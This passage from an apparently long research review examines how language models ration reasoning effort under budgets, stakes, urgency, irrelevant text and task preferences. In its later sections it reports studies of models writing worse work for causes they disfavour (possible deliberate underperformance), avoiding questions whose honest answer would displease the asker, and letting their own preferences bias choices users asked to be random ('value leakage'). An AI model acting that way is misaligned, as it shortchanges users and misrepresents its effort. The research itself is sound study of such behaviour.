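(points from the plan − points from a random order) / (points from a perfect plan − points from a random order)

If a random order earns 6 points and a perfect plan earns 12, a plan that earns 9 points gets a score of 0.5, and one that earns 3 points gets −0.5. The perfect plan uses the recorded results, which the model isn't given.

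Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The problems came from AIME, GPQA Diamond, a programming benchmark and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. When the researchers treated the token allocations as advice and counted each problem's recorded token use, the average efficiency was 0.10, barely better than a random order. When they enforced the allocations, a problem earned a point only if its allocation covered its recorded token use, and the plan lost the whole allocation either way. Average efficiency then fell to −0.60, and the plans missed 88% of the points a perfect plan would have earned, compared with 50% when the allocations were only advice.

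Underestimating how many tokens problems needed caused most of the drop. In the half-budget plans examined most closely, 80% of the chosen problems got fewer tokens than the model had previously used on them, typically about a quarter as many. Keeping the same problems in the same order but splitting the budget equally recovered 57% of the loss. Giving each problem the number of tokens the model had previously used on it, plus 20%, recovered 89%. The enforced score was also negative in 66 of 71 sets made up entirely of problems the model had solved before, so problems it couldn't solve weren't the main cause.

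The −0.60 figure overstates how bad the plans are. The random order in the formula always uses the recorded reasoning lengths, even in the enforced version, so it doesn't have to predict anything. This puts plans that do have to predict at a disadvantage. The recorded lengths also come from reasoning the model wrote without a budget, and it might have solved the same problems with less.

A follow-up test addressed that last point. Three models tried the problems again, this time with an instruction to stay within the number of tokens they had chosen themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within its limit on 37% of problems, GLM 5.1 on 16% and Kimi K2.5 on 6%. Accuracy rose from 14% to 16% for Gemini, from 9% to 17% for GLM and from 8% to 13% for Kimi, so the instruction did no obvious harm, but the models still exceeded their limits on most problems. This is the most direct evidence here against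 a rule that ends reasoning when the planned tokens run out. However, the models faced no penalty for exceeding their limits, and the study didn't include the strongest models of 2026.

The models did show some ability to leave problems out of their plans. In another test, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed in unanswerable questions, which lacked necessary information. Across ten models, the plans omitted 26% of these questions when extended reasoning was off and 47% when it was on. Across all 30 configurations, unanswerable questions received 51% of the planned tokens, although they made up 62.5% of the questions on average.

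### Setting hopeless problems aside

Developers often divide computation among problems by giving harder ones more. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, argues that this is right only when the budget is large for the difficulty of the problems. He considers repeated independent attempts, each with a chance p of success. After k failures, the next attempt adds

p · (1 − p)ᵏ

to the expected number of problems solved. For the sixteenth attempt, this is about 0.001 if p is 0.001, since the attempt will almost surely fail. It is 0.00002 if p is 0.5, since an earlier attempt has almost surely succeeded. The peak is 0.024, at p = 1/16. The best allocation therefore gives most to problems of middling difficulty and nothing to hopeless ones. The fixed-budget formula gave the same pattern for tokens.

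Bae tested this on stored answers from open models, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. The table compares the best possible allocation with the best published version of "harder gets more", which aims for a 95% chance of success on each problem, up to a cap. Both used the true success rates.

| Problems and model | Success rate per attempt | Possible gain over equal shares (points) | Share of the gain that "harder gets more" captured |
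|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% |

Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among inputs and found at least 13 whose methods give the hardest inputs the most attempts, with no exception for hopeless ones. Many of the tests in those papers used budgets large enough to make this rule nearly optimal, so Bae doesn't claim that the methods were wrong in those settings. Language models did much of the sorting for the survey, so 13 is a rough lower bound.

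Setting problems aside also requires knowing which ones are hopeless. Bae gave a system a checker that confirmed each success and let it choose which unsolved problem to try next. When the system had records of how a related model had done on the same problems, it solved 27% of the hardest set, compared with 14% when it took the problems in turn. Without those records, no method he tried did noticeably better than working through them in order, as in the twenty-problem example.

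Reading the problems was a poor guide to which ones the weak models could solve. When Gemini and Claude judged the difficulty of 128 competition problems, their judgements correlated at 0.77 to 0.81 with the success rates of the strong Llama model, but only at 0.36 to 0.40 with those of the weak Pythia models. A problem can be hopeless for one model without looking unusual. A model that keeps writing on such a problem may give no weight to the tokens it uses, or it may lack any signal that it should stop.

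Bae's analysis covers whole attempts, not the length of a single trace, and most of the models in it are older. It applies to a single trace only if each new stretch of reasoning is like a fresh attempt, which is roughly the assumption in the stopping example.

Other software can also decide for a model how much computation is worthwhile. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, set a penalty λ for each sampled answer and, for each question, found the number of samples that maximized accuracy minus the total penalty. They adjusted λ until average computation met a target, then trained a small classifier to predict the best number of samples from easily computed features such as the length of the question. With a budget of two answers per question, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on competition mathematics rose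 from 51.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.1% for a perfect allocation. The combined system explicitly penalizes computation and uses more of it where the gain in accuracy justifies it. But the penalty affects only the classifier's choice of how many answers to sample, and DeepSeek-V3 generates each answer in the same way whatever λ is.

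## Do rewards, urgency and other wording change how much a model reasons?

Changing the stakes while keeping the problem the same can show whether a model treats using more tokens as a drawback. A larger reward should lead to more reasoning only if there is such a drawback for the reward to outweigh.

A clean test would give a reasoning model the same problems several times, change only the stated value of a correct answer, and record both reasoning tokens and accuracy. The problems should range from easy to hard, because the budget formula predicts that higher stakes add the most tokens on hard problems that are still worth attempting.

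Extra tokens on hard problems wouldn't settle the matter, though. Suppose a model reads "this one matters" as a request to be thorough and makes every trace 20% longer. Traces on hard problems start out longer, so they gain the most tokens in this case too. Percentages are more informative. Under the formula, doubling the value lengthens the budget by 23% at τ = 1, by 50% at τ = 5 and by about 240% at τ = 15, whereas a general habit of thoroughness adds the same percentage everywhere. (The exact figures depend on the exponential curve.)

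Another useful test would be to double both the value of the answer and the price of a token. This leaves the best budget unchanged, so a model that weighs value against price shouldn't change its reasoning length, but one that reacts to important-sounding language probably would.

Each existing experiment lacks part of this design. The exams in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* came fairly close, since the questions had different point values and the researchers measured the length of the reasoning on each. Token use was only weakly related to point value, but the questions also differed in other ways.

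### Promised pay

Economists often measure effort by paying people to do dull tasks, such as counting the zeros in a table. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) checked whether language models could do such tasks in people's place and whether promising the models money made any difference. They tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks, with 20 attempts per task under each of five prompts.

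Average accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt said there was no pay and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 for each correct answer. When the prompt also told the models that they were human participants in an experiment, accuracy was 68.6% with pay and without it. Each figure rests on 3,680 answers, so an average gain of three points would probably have shown up. (Several of the printed p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the raw accuracies make the point without them.)

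Belotti and colleagues conclude that a language model can't adjust its effort and in effect always works at its maximum, because the prompt's wording doesn't alter the underlying computation. This is roughly true of the computation behind each token, but a reasoning model can still vary the number of tokens. Belotti and colleagues report token use only for a neutral prompt that didn't mention money. The students in Nairobi took 40% longer over their answers when the stakes were high but hardly did any better, so a study that recorded only accuracy would have missed their extra effort too.

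The design also limited how much extra reasoning could raise accuracy. Reasoning and answer together could use at most 2,048 tokens, and any response over that limit counted as wrong. Average accuracy was already at least 90% on four of the tasks. It was 27.2% on counting zeros and 37.0% on copying a string of symbols, but both tasks depend heavily on how well a model reads an image. Longer reasoning should help with the 6×6 Sudoku puzzles, where accuracy was 25.0%, but it also risked exceeding the token limit. Every prompt, including the one that said there would be no pay, asked the model to be as accurate as possible.

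Another possibility is that a model has no use for fifty cents, or gives no weight to a promise that nobody will keep. Numbers in a prompt can matter when they affect the outcome of a game. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found that five reasoning models misstated their private valuations less often as the penalty for doing so rose, though the paper didn't study reasoning length.

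### Rewards, threats and discouragement

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of wording on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and small Llama and Mistral models. None of these writes a long reasoning trace, so the study measured the length of the answer instead. Its 1,305 tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion.

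Before each task, the researchers added one of ten short framings. Eight were meant to motivate the model, for example by promising it $1,000, threatening it with punishment or a loss of money, appealing to guilt, or encouraging it. Of the other two, one described the task as meaningless and the other described it as futile, telling the model that the task was probably too hard for it and that there was no point in trying hard.

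Discouragement had the clearest effect. Both discouraging framings shortened the answers of all five models and lowered the ratings that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave them for effort and overall quality. The effects of the motivating framings varied by model, but these framings tended to raise effort more than quality. Threatening a loss of money was the most reliable. It consistently lengthened answers, and in every model except Llama it raised reported motivation, effort and quality more than promising money did.

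The study's design may explain some of the difference between the effects of encouragement and discouragement. Nahum and colleagues capped answers at 1,000 tokens, so encouragement couldn't add much to answers already near the cap, while discouragement could still shorten them. The judge's effort scores may also reflect answer length, in which case the scores and length aren't independent measures.

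The stronger response to losses is hard to explain as a simple trade-off. The budget formula depends on the gap in value between a right answer and a wrong one. Gaining $1,000 for success and losing $1,000 for failure produce the same gap, so they should produce the same amount of thinking. Nahum and colleagues point out that people also often react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain.

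The researchers also had the models choose between tasks. Each of 1,500 pairs contained one task with a framing and one without. They told the model to pick one and do it, but stopped it once it had chosen. The table shows how often each model picked the framed task. Without any framing, the figure would be about 50%.

| Model | $1,000 reward | Threat of punishment | Described as futile |
|---|---|---|---|
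| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 43.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 83.7% | 75.6% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 78.6% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 50.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.9% | 62.5% | 2.4% |
| Average | 81.1% | 62.1% | 12.5% |

A promised reward can change what a model chooses, even though the model can't spend the money. The avoidance of futile tasks is weak evidence of effort costs, because a model that chose tasks only by their chance of success would also avoid one it expected to fail. The threat of punishment produced the strangest result. A threat should push a model toward the other task if switching avoids the punishment, but three of the five models picked the threatened task more often. They may have treated the threat as a sign that the task was important, or that someone expected them to do it.

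The models also rated their own motivation for each task from 0 to 100. These ratings were stable when the researchers asked twice (an average correlation of 0.88). Without any framing, the models rated the tasks they chose about 12 points higher than the ones they turned down. The ratings correlated only weakly with answer length (0.18 to 0.30), and even this weak correlation may not reflect effort, because the tasks included physical actions and unethical requests, for which a short refusal is the right answer.

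### Praise for caution

A reasoning model's hidden trace is a better place to look for extra effort than its answer. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (2025), Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B the same arithmetic and calendar problems with two different prompts. One praised caution and rewarded admitting uncertainty, while the other praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers.

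Traces were about 546 characters, or very roughly 140 tokens, longer with praise for caution than with praise for competence. The difference was almost the same at medium and high effort. Each condition had 24 runs. At medium effort, 15 answers were correct under each prompt. At high effort the counts were 19 against 16, a difference that could easily be chance. There were eight confident wrong answers with praise for competence and four with praise for caution.

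Ahmed and colleagues had no neutral prompt, so it isn't clear whether praise for caution lengthened the traces or the request for concise answers shortened them. Another of their comparisons suggests that the request for brevity matters. They told the model either that someone would review its reasoning and it should show its steps, or that it should give only the final answer as briefly as possible. Trace lengths differed by 1,100 to 1,300 characters, about twice the difference in the earlier comparison, although neither prompt offered the model anything for a correct answer.

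### Hurry

Urgency tests the other side of the trade-off. If a user is in a hurry, the time each token takes matters more to them, which amounts to a higher λ. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six models 2,017 questions, with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and OpenBookQA, a test of common-sense science. Two of the models were reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

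| Model and test | Tokens, normal | Tokens, urgent | Change | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, OpenBookQA | 793 | 695 | −12.3% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 759 | 655 | −13.7% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 6,847 | 6,332 | −7.5% | 59.5% | 62.4% |
| Distilled Llama, OpenBookQA | 784 | 683 | −12.9% | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| Distilled Llama, GSM8K | 464 | 441 | −5.0% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
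| Distilled Llama, GPQA | 5,106 | 5,065 | −0.8% | 33.8% | 38.0% |

Averaged over all six models, urgency shortened responses by 10.6% on OpenBookQA, 8.4% on GSM8K and 5.5% on GPQA. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sensible balance, in which models shorten their responses when the user is in a hurry but shorten them less on harder questions.

The budget formula predicts larger percentage cuts on harder questions. Doubling the price of a token cuts the best budget by 23% at τ = 1 and by 50% at τ = 5, and at τ = 15 the agent should give up. The models made their smallest percentage cuts on the hardest questions, so they don't seem to have weighed tokens against accuracy as the formula does. They may instead have dropped optional explanation, which probably makes up a larger share of a short response. The three tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty.

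Wang and colleagues suggest that hurrying may have improved accuracy on GPQA by cutting out unnecessary exploration. That can't fully explain the result for the distilled Llama model, whose accuracy rose by about four points while its responses got less than 1% shorter.

Their other experiment, BombRush, comes closer to imposing a penalty for reasoning. A model has to find a hidden bomb on an 8×8 grid before it explodes. At each step the model sees the time left, writes some reasoning and moves one square. The reasoning uses up time, and in their example 500 tokens take five seconds. In a version with a treasure and no time limit, token use per step stayed fairly stable. With the bomb, QwQ wrote less and less as time ran out, and an ordinary Llama model also cut back. Qwen-2.5-72B hardly changed, though it was already brief.

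QwQ's behaviour is some of the better evidence that a reasoning model can ration its tokens. But the game itself penalises token use, so even a model with no effort cost of its own should economise to reach the bomb. Wang and colleagues also didn't vary how much finding the bomb was worth. The shrinking countdown may also cue the model to be brief without any trade-off being calculated.

Negotiations with a deadline give some support to that last explanation. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar had pairs of models negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The GPT-5.1 model behind ChatGPT closed 4% of deals when it was told only the total time at the start, and 32% when it was also told the remaining time at every turn. With a limit on turns instead of time, it closed at least 98%, so it could negotiate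 well enough.

The model reasoned about as much with the countdown (67 tokens per turn) as without it (65). The main change was that it accepted offers far more often, although the offers themselves were about as good as before. Sehgal and colleagues also tested replacing the countdown with a reminder at each turn that the deadline was approaching and the model should act with urgency. The reminder led to even more deals than the countdown, although it contained less information. An agent calculating the value of its remaining time should find the exact time left more useful than the reminder.

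Other models in the study used so much time reasoning that they could barely negotiate. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 reasoning tokens per turn and averaged about two and a half turns per negotiation. Its deal rate was 1.0% without the countdown and 3.3% with it. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model closed about 31% of deals with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it wrote about 2,500 tokens per turn and closed between 0% and 3%. Both models had a strong incentive to reason less, but they evidently didn't cut back enough.

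### Irrelevant text

All of these prompts gave the model some reason, good or bad, to change how long it reasoned. *Reasoning Shift* (April 2026) shows that reasoning length can change as much or more when the prompt gives no such reason. In one experiment, five models attempted 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with the problems presented either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

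| Model | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |

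Across the five models, the more a model cut its reasoning, the more accuracy it lost, but five models are too few to support a firm conclusion. When the researchers repeated the comparison 50 times on each of 30 problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones.

Putting two unrelated problems in one prompt also cut the reasoning per problem by 28% to 41%. An unrelated problem earlier in the conversation had a smaller effect on the olympiad problems, and Kimi K2 wrote slightly more. The largest cut was on GPQA, where an earlier problem reduced Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning by 74%, from 12,927 tokens to 3,334. Its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so most of the tokens it dropped can't have improved accuracy much.

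Most of the missing text comes after the model has reached a candidate answer, when it would normally recheck its work. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this directly, the researchers took nearly finished traces from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no Shakespeare and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. It also wrote "wait" about half as often with the 16,000 tokens. The preceding reasoning was identical, so the difference must come from the prompt.

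Irrelevant text also raised the model's confidence. When the researchers had Qwen3-32B rate its confidence in partial solutions it had written without any Shakespeare, it gave 62.0% of them the highest score. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text added, it gave the highest score to 90.4% of the same solutions. A model that stops once its confidence is high enough would therefore stop too early, even if its stopping rule hadn't changed.

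Asking for more effort didn't stop irrelevant text from shortening the models' reasoning. The researchers used a prompt written for DeepSeek's V4 that demands maximum reasoning effort. They report that it lengthened traces by 10–15% on average, though their figures show increases of 14–15% in GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 and none in Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B's traces were still 51% shorter with the irrelevant text than without it, the same as before. When the problems followed Shakespeare text, the prompt raised accuracy by about three to four points in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 but lowered it by about two in GPT-OSS. In the two models whose traces grew longer, the percentage increase was nearly the same with and without the irrelevant text, which looks more like the effect of a general instruction to write more than a fresh judgement of what each problem needed.

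Forcing a recheck with the irrelevant text still present helped Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 less than that prompt did. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the shortened traces, Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt, and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the 72.7% the model scored on the problems alone. So the irrelevant text made checks less effective as well as less common.

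The researchers suspect that models learn when to recheck their work from training on short, clean prompts, and that this habit doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar prompts. Results from Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from several stages of training, offer some support. The version without reasoning training wrote slightly more after irrelevant text, while every version with reasoning training wrote less. Training a reasoning version on examples padded with irrelevant text brought the length of its reasoning almost back to normal. This training also raised its accuracy on a set of competition problems from 91.4% to 93.8% when the problems followed Shakespeare text, compared with 96.1% without the extra text. The researchers don't claim to know what happens inside the network, and they acknowledge that models may have a more general difficulty with long inputs.

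On easier problems, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, which complicates any test of stakes. If an experimenter compares a bare question with one that includes three paragraphs explaining that a patient's life depends on the answer, the extra text might shorten the reasoning and hide a real effect of the stakes. The low-stakes prompt should therefore include an equally long story in which little depends on the answer.

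### Trade-off, request or habit?

The models could be weighing the value of thinking against the effort it takes, responding to an implied request to be brief or careful, or imitating how people write in similar situations.

The idea that models weigh the cost of reasoning against its value has the least support. A bare promise of pay didn't change accuracy, urgency shortened reasoning by the smallest percentage on the hardest questions, and the models in the exam experiment mostly ignored point values. Published training rewards also do little to teach this trade-off, since they don't vary with how much an answer matters. The main evidence for the idea comes from BombRush, where the task itself attached a cost to tokens. Reasoning models may still respond to stakes, because the largest study of promised pay didn't report whether it changed the length of their reasoning.

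Instruction-following explains more of the results. The wording that changed length most reliably was usually close to an instruction, such as telling the model to answer quickly, to show its steps, or that there was no point in trying hard. A promise of $0.50, which contains no instruction, had no detectable effect. The reminder to act with urgency also worked better than a countdown. A threat to take money away is harder to classify, but a reader could easily take it as a demand for care.

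Imitation better explains the more human oddities, such as the stronger response to losses. In a survey by Nahum and colleagues, people rated how motivated a typical person would be to do tasks from a set of 60, and the models' ratings of their own motivation correlated with these answers at 0.47. The models even reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do, presumably because of what people have written about animal shelters. But if models imitated people's response to pay, we would expect pay to change their accuracy when the prompt told them they were human participants, and it didn't then either.

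It is hard to tell whether a model is obeying a hurried request or imitating how people respond to one, since it may have learned what such a request implies by reading people's answers. Neither obedience nor imitation explains the effect of Shakespeare, which contains no instruction and matches no obvious human habit. That effect looks more like a fault in how the model judges whether it has finished.

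An experimenter could distinguish a trade-off from obedience or imitation by removing words about importance from the prompt. The prompt could say that problems marked with a square are worth 100 points and those marked with a circle are worth 1, with the marks swapped in half of the trials. People don't habitually think harder about squares, and a square isn't an instruction to be careful. If the reasoning traces were longer for the 100-point problems, and by a larger percentage when the problems were harder, obedience and imitation would be much weaker explanations.

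## Do models work less on tasks they disfavour?

A model that disfavours a task might avoid it when given a choice, or do it with less reasoning or care when assigned it. Low effort directly lowers performance on assigned work, while avoidance doesn't affect it. Evidence that a model avoids a task also doesn't show that it would put less effort into the task if assigned it, since many people who would never volunteer to do the accounts do them carefully when it's their job.

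Here, a model "disfavours" a task or outcome if it regularly gives that option low ratings or picks the alternative, whether or not the model feels anything.

### Short lists and long lists

The most thorough study of avoidance, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026), offered 20 models a choice between two lists of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other. The model then had to do the list it picked. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The choices ranged from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160, with shorter lists for metaphors, and each model made 900 choices.

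Eighty metaphors take far more text than eighty Roman numerals, so a simple count of choices would mix up tedium and length. For each model and each kind of task, Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a curve,

P(model picks the shorter list) = σ(a + b · log₂ T)

where T is the average number of tokens the shorter list takes, including any reasoning, and σ is the S-shaped function that Ouro's gate also uses. They averaged each curve over the range of lengths the model typically produced. Their measure of tedium aversion, Δ, is the average for tedious tasks minus the average for creative ones. A model that picks the shorter list 70% of the time for tedious tasks and 40% of the time for creative ones has a Δ of 0.3. A model that minds only length should have a Δ near zero.

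The models were usually more likely to pick the shorter list when the task was tedious, and Δ rose with their scores on an index of general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned (95% interval roughly 0.37 to 0.96) and 0.58 among the nine that ran without reasoning (roughly −0.14 to 0.90). With so few models in each group, the rise may be no steadier in reasoning models than in the others. Wang and colleagues chart Δ for each model but summarise it with these correlations, which measure how steadily Δ rises with capability, not how large Δ is.

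The source of the rise differed between the two groups. Among models without reasoning, the more capable ones mainly picked short tedious lists more often, while the more capable reasoning models also picked long creative lists more often.

Capable models don't seem to avoid work in general. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time and a set of tools, the more capable ones made more tool calls (a correlation of 0.65) and covered more topics. Some of what models avoid has little to do with workload. In a separate experiment, where models chose which of two questions to answer, they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. A model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

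### Is tedium aversion an effort cost?

Picking the short list of conversions fits the third of the five signatures, avoiding the more demanding of two tasks that carry the same reward. The experiment didn't test the other four. It never varied the reward, and each model did only the list it had picked, so the results can't show whether a model works less on a task it disfavours. The experiment could be extended to look for an exchange rate between tasks by asking how many metaphors a model would write to avoid fifty conversions, much as Westbrook and colleagues priced a memory task in dollars.

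A simple effort cost makes the results on creative tasks hard to explain. The budget formula assigns the same cost to every token, so a model with that cost should avoid long creative lists too. The cost could vary with the kind of work, which seems reasonable for people, or the models may see more value in ten metaphors than in five. Choices between lists can't separate these explanations because they reveal only the value minus the cost.

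Wang and colleagues argue that training to save tokens can't explain tedium aversion, because Δ compares tasks of equal length. That rules out a flat penalty on length, but a model could still have learned to write less on some kinds of task than on others. Developers can easily combine a length penalty with a check on the answer when the task is a conversion or a sort, while the people or models that grade creative writing may well reward longer responses. A model trained this way would have a positive Δ even if it had no dislike of tedium.

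Another possibility is that models prefer short lists to avoid mistakes. If a model gets each conversion right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 and a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160. Metaphors carry no such risk. But weaker models make more mistakes, so they should prefer short lists more strongly, and Wang and colleagues found the reverse. This explanation works only if weaker models are also bad at anticipating their mistakes.

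Imitation is harder to rule out. People often complain in writing about alphabetising things and seldom about inventing metaphors, so a model could have learned the attitude from its training text, and a more capable model might have learned it more accurately. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them, since developers would like their models to do tedious work. But a model can still copy a human preference that nobody meant to train into it. Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of the models from before assistant training, which would have helped to trace the preference's origin.

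The models may also have been guessing what the user wanted. The prompt didn't say how many items anyone needed, and a user with twenty crossword clues has more to choose from than a user with ten. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that another model will do the list it doesn't choose. The user would then get both lists, so a remaining preference for the short one couldn't be an attempt to please the user.

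### Writing for a cause the model ranks low

One can test whether models work less on an assigned task by keeping the task fixed and changing what success would bring about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models and four kinds of writing: essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese.

The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of one nationality or another, and fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. Each model then wrote two texts for a competition, and was told each time that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. For one text, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and for the other, from the bottom third.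 Three AI judges compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes.

| Comparison | How often the first text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Explicit demand for effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

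How the models ranked the tasks made no detectable difference to quality. The second row shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell when they did. Demanding effort also made the texts longer, by an average of 66 words for incident reports.

The last row is the best evidence in the study that models do worse work for a cause they disfavour. It holds after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, and the effect was largest for grant abstracts, where the harmful version won just 29.9% of the time. But the harmful causes didn't come from the models' own rankings. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the weak writing may be a diluted form of refusal. (Poor work alone doesn't show deliberate underperformance.)

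The difference between the first and last rows may also come from the range of outcomes. In three of the four sets that the models ranked, every outcome saved lives, so even the lowest-ranked one was good. A model could write equally well for any good cause but worse for a bad one. The fourth set consisted of government policies and probably included some that a model would oppose, so the flat result there is somewhat more informative.

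A UK AI Security Institute study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), also found that models' preferences had little effect on assigned work. It measured how much five leading models favoured various entities. These preferences predicted the models' donation advice and which requests they refused, but the results for task performance were mixed, with no effect on complex tasks that used tools.

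Zhou and Ackerman varied the outcome and not the task, which helps avoid a confound. A model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about their study. If so, models would do worse on the tasks they rate low even if they tried equally hard on all of them.

### Persistence when every attempt fails

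A smaller experiment, in an appendix to *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, July 2026), did find a link between a model's preferences and its effort. Value leakage is their name for cases where a model's own values influence its answer against the user's wishes. For the experiment, they told a model to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times it tried before giving up. They also asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much it would like a donation to each recipient.

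The models tried more often for recipients they rated higher, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients per model, Claude's correlation alone is clearly larger than chance would produce.

The task was equally hard for every recipient, and because no attempt could succeed, the number of attempts shows exactly when the model quit. The model tried longer for recipients it liked better, just as the solver in the earlier stopping example kept going longer when a solution was worth more. Here, the value depended on the model's own preferences. This result is closer to the second signature, more effort at higher stakes, than the results of the experiments with promised money.

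Models may also give up sooner out of caution rather than lack of effort. Some recipients were politically sensitive, and GPT-5.5 refused to send money to the Democratic National Committee in all 50 of its runs and to the Chinese Communist Party in 16 of 50. Betley and colleagues excluded refusals from the count, but a model that is uneasy about a payment might still stop after two errors to check with the user. Liking the recipient also can't explain why Claude and Gemini tried more often when the user let them choose the recipient than when the user assigned the recipients they tended to choose.

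Retries and writing quality are indirect measures of how much a model reasons. A more direct test would compare the number of reasoning tokens a model uses for the same calculation in two otherwise identical prompts, one about the accounts of a charity it rates highly and the other about those of an organisation it rates poorly.

### Does more reasoning serve the model's preferences?

If models used reasoning to get what they prefer, more reasoning should bring their answers closer to their preferences. Betley and colleagues have evidence on this from a task where preferences should play no role. They had models rate 100 weekend activities in Los Angeles, from hikes to hunting trips, 20 times each. In separate conversations, a user described two of the activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random. They measured bias as the correlation, across activities, between the average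 rating and how often the model picked the activity.

GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort had a correlation of 0.82. Giving it a tool that returned the current time to the microsecond, an easy source of random digits, only lowered this to 0.53. The model often checked the time before deciding which digits would mean which activity. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14.

The bias fell at higher effort settings in both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Claude showed none at maximum effort. GPT-5.5's correlation was nearly the same at high effort (0.81) as at extra high, so the decline wasn't smooth. Claude skipped its reasoning trace less often at higher settings, but this doesn't seem to explain the decline, because its bias was about the same with or without a trace.

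Extra reasoning brought the models' picks closer to what the user had asked for. We would expect the opposite if it served the models' own ends, because a model with more room to think could find cleverer ways to rig a random choice, and the time tool made rigging easy. Betley and colleagues suggest that the models may intend to be unbiased but need enough reasoning to correct a default bias. If that is right, a model's preferences influence its picks more when it reasons less.

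The models may have been protecting users by steering them away from activities that are risky or bad for their reputation. To test this, Betley and colleagues also had the models rate how good each activity would be for the user. The two sets of ratings were closely related, so the researchers calculated how well each predicted the models' picks with the other held constant. The table gives the results without tools.

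| Model and effort | Model's preference, user's welfare held constant | User's welfare, model's preference held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.39 | 0.03 |

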